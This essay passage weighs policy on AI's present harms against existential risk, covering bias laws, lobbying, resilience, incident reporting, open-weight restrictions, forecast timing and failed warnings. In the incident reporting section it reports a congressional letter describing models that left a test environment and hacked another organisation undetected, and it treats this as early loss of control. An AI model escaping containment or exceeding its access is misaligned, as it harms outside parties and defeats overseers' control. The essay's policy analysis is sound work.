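Efforts to regulate bias fared worst among those aimed at present harms. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, including in Colorado, where legislators greatly narrowed their 2024 law. Fear of extinction probably wasn't the reason, since the states did so little about it that year. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced which laws states passed. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, while exempting areas such as child safety. If anything crowded out bias, it may have been other present harms that were safer to legislate on.

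Legislatures have paid little attention to job loss from AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used language models to classify about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% concerned AI and work. Promoting and investing in AI accounted for 55% of the mentions of policy responses, regulating or restricting it for 22%, training for 21%, and compensating workers for only 2%. The study did not measure talk of existential risk, so it can't show whether such talk displaced other topics. But the hope of economic growth seems to take up much more of the time legislators spend on AI than existential risk does.

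Rivalry with China also competes for lawmakers' attention. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used an AI model to research the public statements of every member of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take general AI seriously, the model found nothing substantial from 151, and both parties were preoccupied with China. The author warns that the method is rough. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the race with China to seek lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says talk of a race lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the nation.

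Companies also influence lawmakers more directly, by testifying at hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda. Leach worries that industry witnesses shaped how senators understood those harms and which remedies seemed feasible.

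Neither side has achieved much at the federal level. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports. Some politicians raise both kinds of concern. In August, Representative Greg Casar led a call for hearings with the heads of AI companies, in a letter that cited both the dangers of advanced models and the displacement of millions of workers, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

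The neglected risks also include both present and future ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate about 1,000 documents, mostly American federal proposals, on their coverage of AI risks. Privacy and security were among the most covered, while environmental harm and the concentration of power were among the least. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) describes longer-term risks, such as dependence on infrastructure designed elsewhere, as less visible in African policy debate than nearer ones.

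Existential warnings are unlikely to be the main cause of weak protection against present harms, because legislators who ignored the warnings would still face lobbying, federal threats and the appeal of economic growth. The warnings may still have weakened protection somewhat, but nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

### Resilience as a middle position

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and protecting things as they are. They expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, and they want to reform those institutions. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics assume that sufficiently powerful AI will remove every practical obstacle, while other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and try to make the technology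 fit them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials will still take years. They think the sceptic is right about the obstacle, but they would go on to ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by allowing more of it to be done in computer simulations.

Kapoor and Narayanan want a range of defences against AI's dangers, centred on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they propose that governments help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own security holes, and pay outside experts who report flaws. Governments would also improve the screening of orders for synthetic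 DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures would be useful against criminals today and more capable AI later.

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience work because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is also a weakness in their plan, which relies on the kind of administration they say the United States lacks. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks.

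A deeper objection is that AI may become too capable for today's protections to work. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. Well-maintained software makes a hospital safer from today's hackers, but it may not protect the hospital from an attacker far better than any of its defenders.

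### Incident reporting and limits on release

Some measures, such as incident reporting, address both present harms and distant risks. Aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and an AI regulator could do the same. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot causes a minor harm once in 10,000 conversations and a serious one once in 10 million. At a million conversations a day, the flaw would cause 100 minor harms a day and a serious one about every ten days. If users report only 1% of the minor harms, the regulator can expect about ten reports before the first serious case. The early reports help today's users, and the staff who learn to investigate them will be better prepared when a more dangerous system fails.

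This works only if small and large failures share causes, and some apparently do. The letter that Casar's office published describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a testing environment and hacked another organisation, and says Anthropic failed to notice for months. It calls the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine". They were real intrusions and also early examples of the loss of control that people worry about in future systems.

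Whom a reporting system helps depends on its details. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but a company could reject thousands of qualified job applicants because of their race without that counting as such an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten cases involving cyberattacks, weapons, psychological harm and groups of interacting AI systems to test rules for deciding which reports need urgent attention. They found design patterns that lead such rules to miss incidents systematically. So one system can cover both present harms and distant risks, but a badly chosen threshold can leave out either.

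Restrictions on releasing powerful models are harder to reconcile with efforts to reduce present harms. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model if it later proves dangerous, so a government worried about catastrophe has a reason to stop its release. But that would make it harder for outside researchers to examine the model for bias, for a small clinic to run it without sending patients' records to a large company, and for security staff to use it to find flaws in their own systems.

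Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions gain at most a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. That time could be valuable if hospitals used it to repair their systems. If nobody used it, the public would bear the burden of the restriction and face the same danger slightly later. How the two aims compare here depends partly on how much resilience a government has already built.

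### How the answer changes with timing

If general AI is decades away, the case for putting present harms first is strong. Fraud and discrimination hurt people every year that legislators delay, while safeguards written now may not suit the AI that people eventually build. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still argued for starting some research on future risks immediately, because nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive. It also acknowledged that some people expected another AI winter first.

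The argument for starting early is stronger for institutions that take years to build. Suppose it takes six years to pass a law creating a regulator, hire its staff and train them to inspect AI systems. Suppose also that the chance of general AI arriving in a given year, if it has not already arrived, is the same every year. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the median wait. The table shows how likely general AI is to arrive before the regulator is ready.

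| Median wait for general AI | If work starts now | If work starts in five years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 5 years | 56% | 78% | 22 points |
| 10 years | 34% | 53% | 19 points |
| 40 years | 10% | 17% | 7 points |

Delaying a new institution does little harm if general AI is probably decades away, but considerable harm if the median forecast is five or ten years. If the median is two years, the delay matters less, because an institution that is slow to set up would probably come too late anyway. Someone who believes the shortest of today's forecasts should therefore prefer measures that work within months, such as giving existing agencies the power to inspect models, over a new body that opens in 2032.

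Shorter forecasts also weaken the distinction between present harms and distant risks. A voter in 2023 could reasonably treat an AI that broke out of its test environment as a distant risk, but in 2026 it is an incident for a regulator to investigate. Job loss is less clearly a present harm. Critics usually list it as one, but Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Much of the concern about jobs is also a forecast. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that existing AI could make catastrophe more likely, for example by shifting power or degrading the information people rely on.

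### What a missed warning would cost

Some recent warnings include dates. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. If this has not happened by 2036, many people will probably conclude that both men were wrong.

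That would be unfair to Hubinger's estimate, which allows nearly a 90% chance of no such disaster. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 10%, as a warning says, or zero. After ten safe years, the listener should still give the warning a 47% chance of having been right. If the warning had put the risk at 90%, that chance would fall to 9%. Careful forecasters should lose little credibility, but headlines and speeches tend to leave out the percentages, and people who remember only "AI could kill us all" may judge every warning as a confident prediction.

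Warnings of extinction are also unusually hard to confirm. Nobody would survive to say they were right, and if safeguards prevent a disaster, the warning will look like a false alarm. People who give such warnings could protect their reputations by also forecasting smaller events that others can check, such as when a model will first carry out a particular kind of attack without help. Correct forecasts would give legislators a reason to listen even though the worst had not happened.

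Warnings that jobs will disappear by a certain date carry the same danger. According to Chueri and Törnberg, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. If 5 million jobs are lost instead, those workers will still need help, but opponents can quote the larger number.

A failed warning could also discredit people who had no part in it. In 2031, for example, legislators who remember being told that the world was about to end may be reluctant to give a regulator money to investigate AI fraud. The damage would probably be greatest if governments had used the warning to justify emergency powers or a ban on useful products. If they had used it to secure hospitals and set up incident reporting, the public would at least still benefit from those measures.

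Dismissing the risk can also damage a movement's credibility. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that much of the political left has mocked or ignored advanced AI, ceding the debate to the right. If AI becomes as capable as its builders expect, few legislators may want advice on bias or jobs from people who spent years calling it hype, even though those people were right about these harms from the start.
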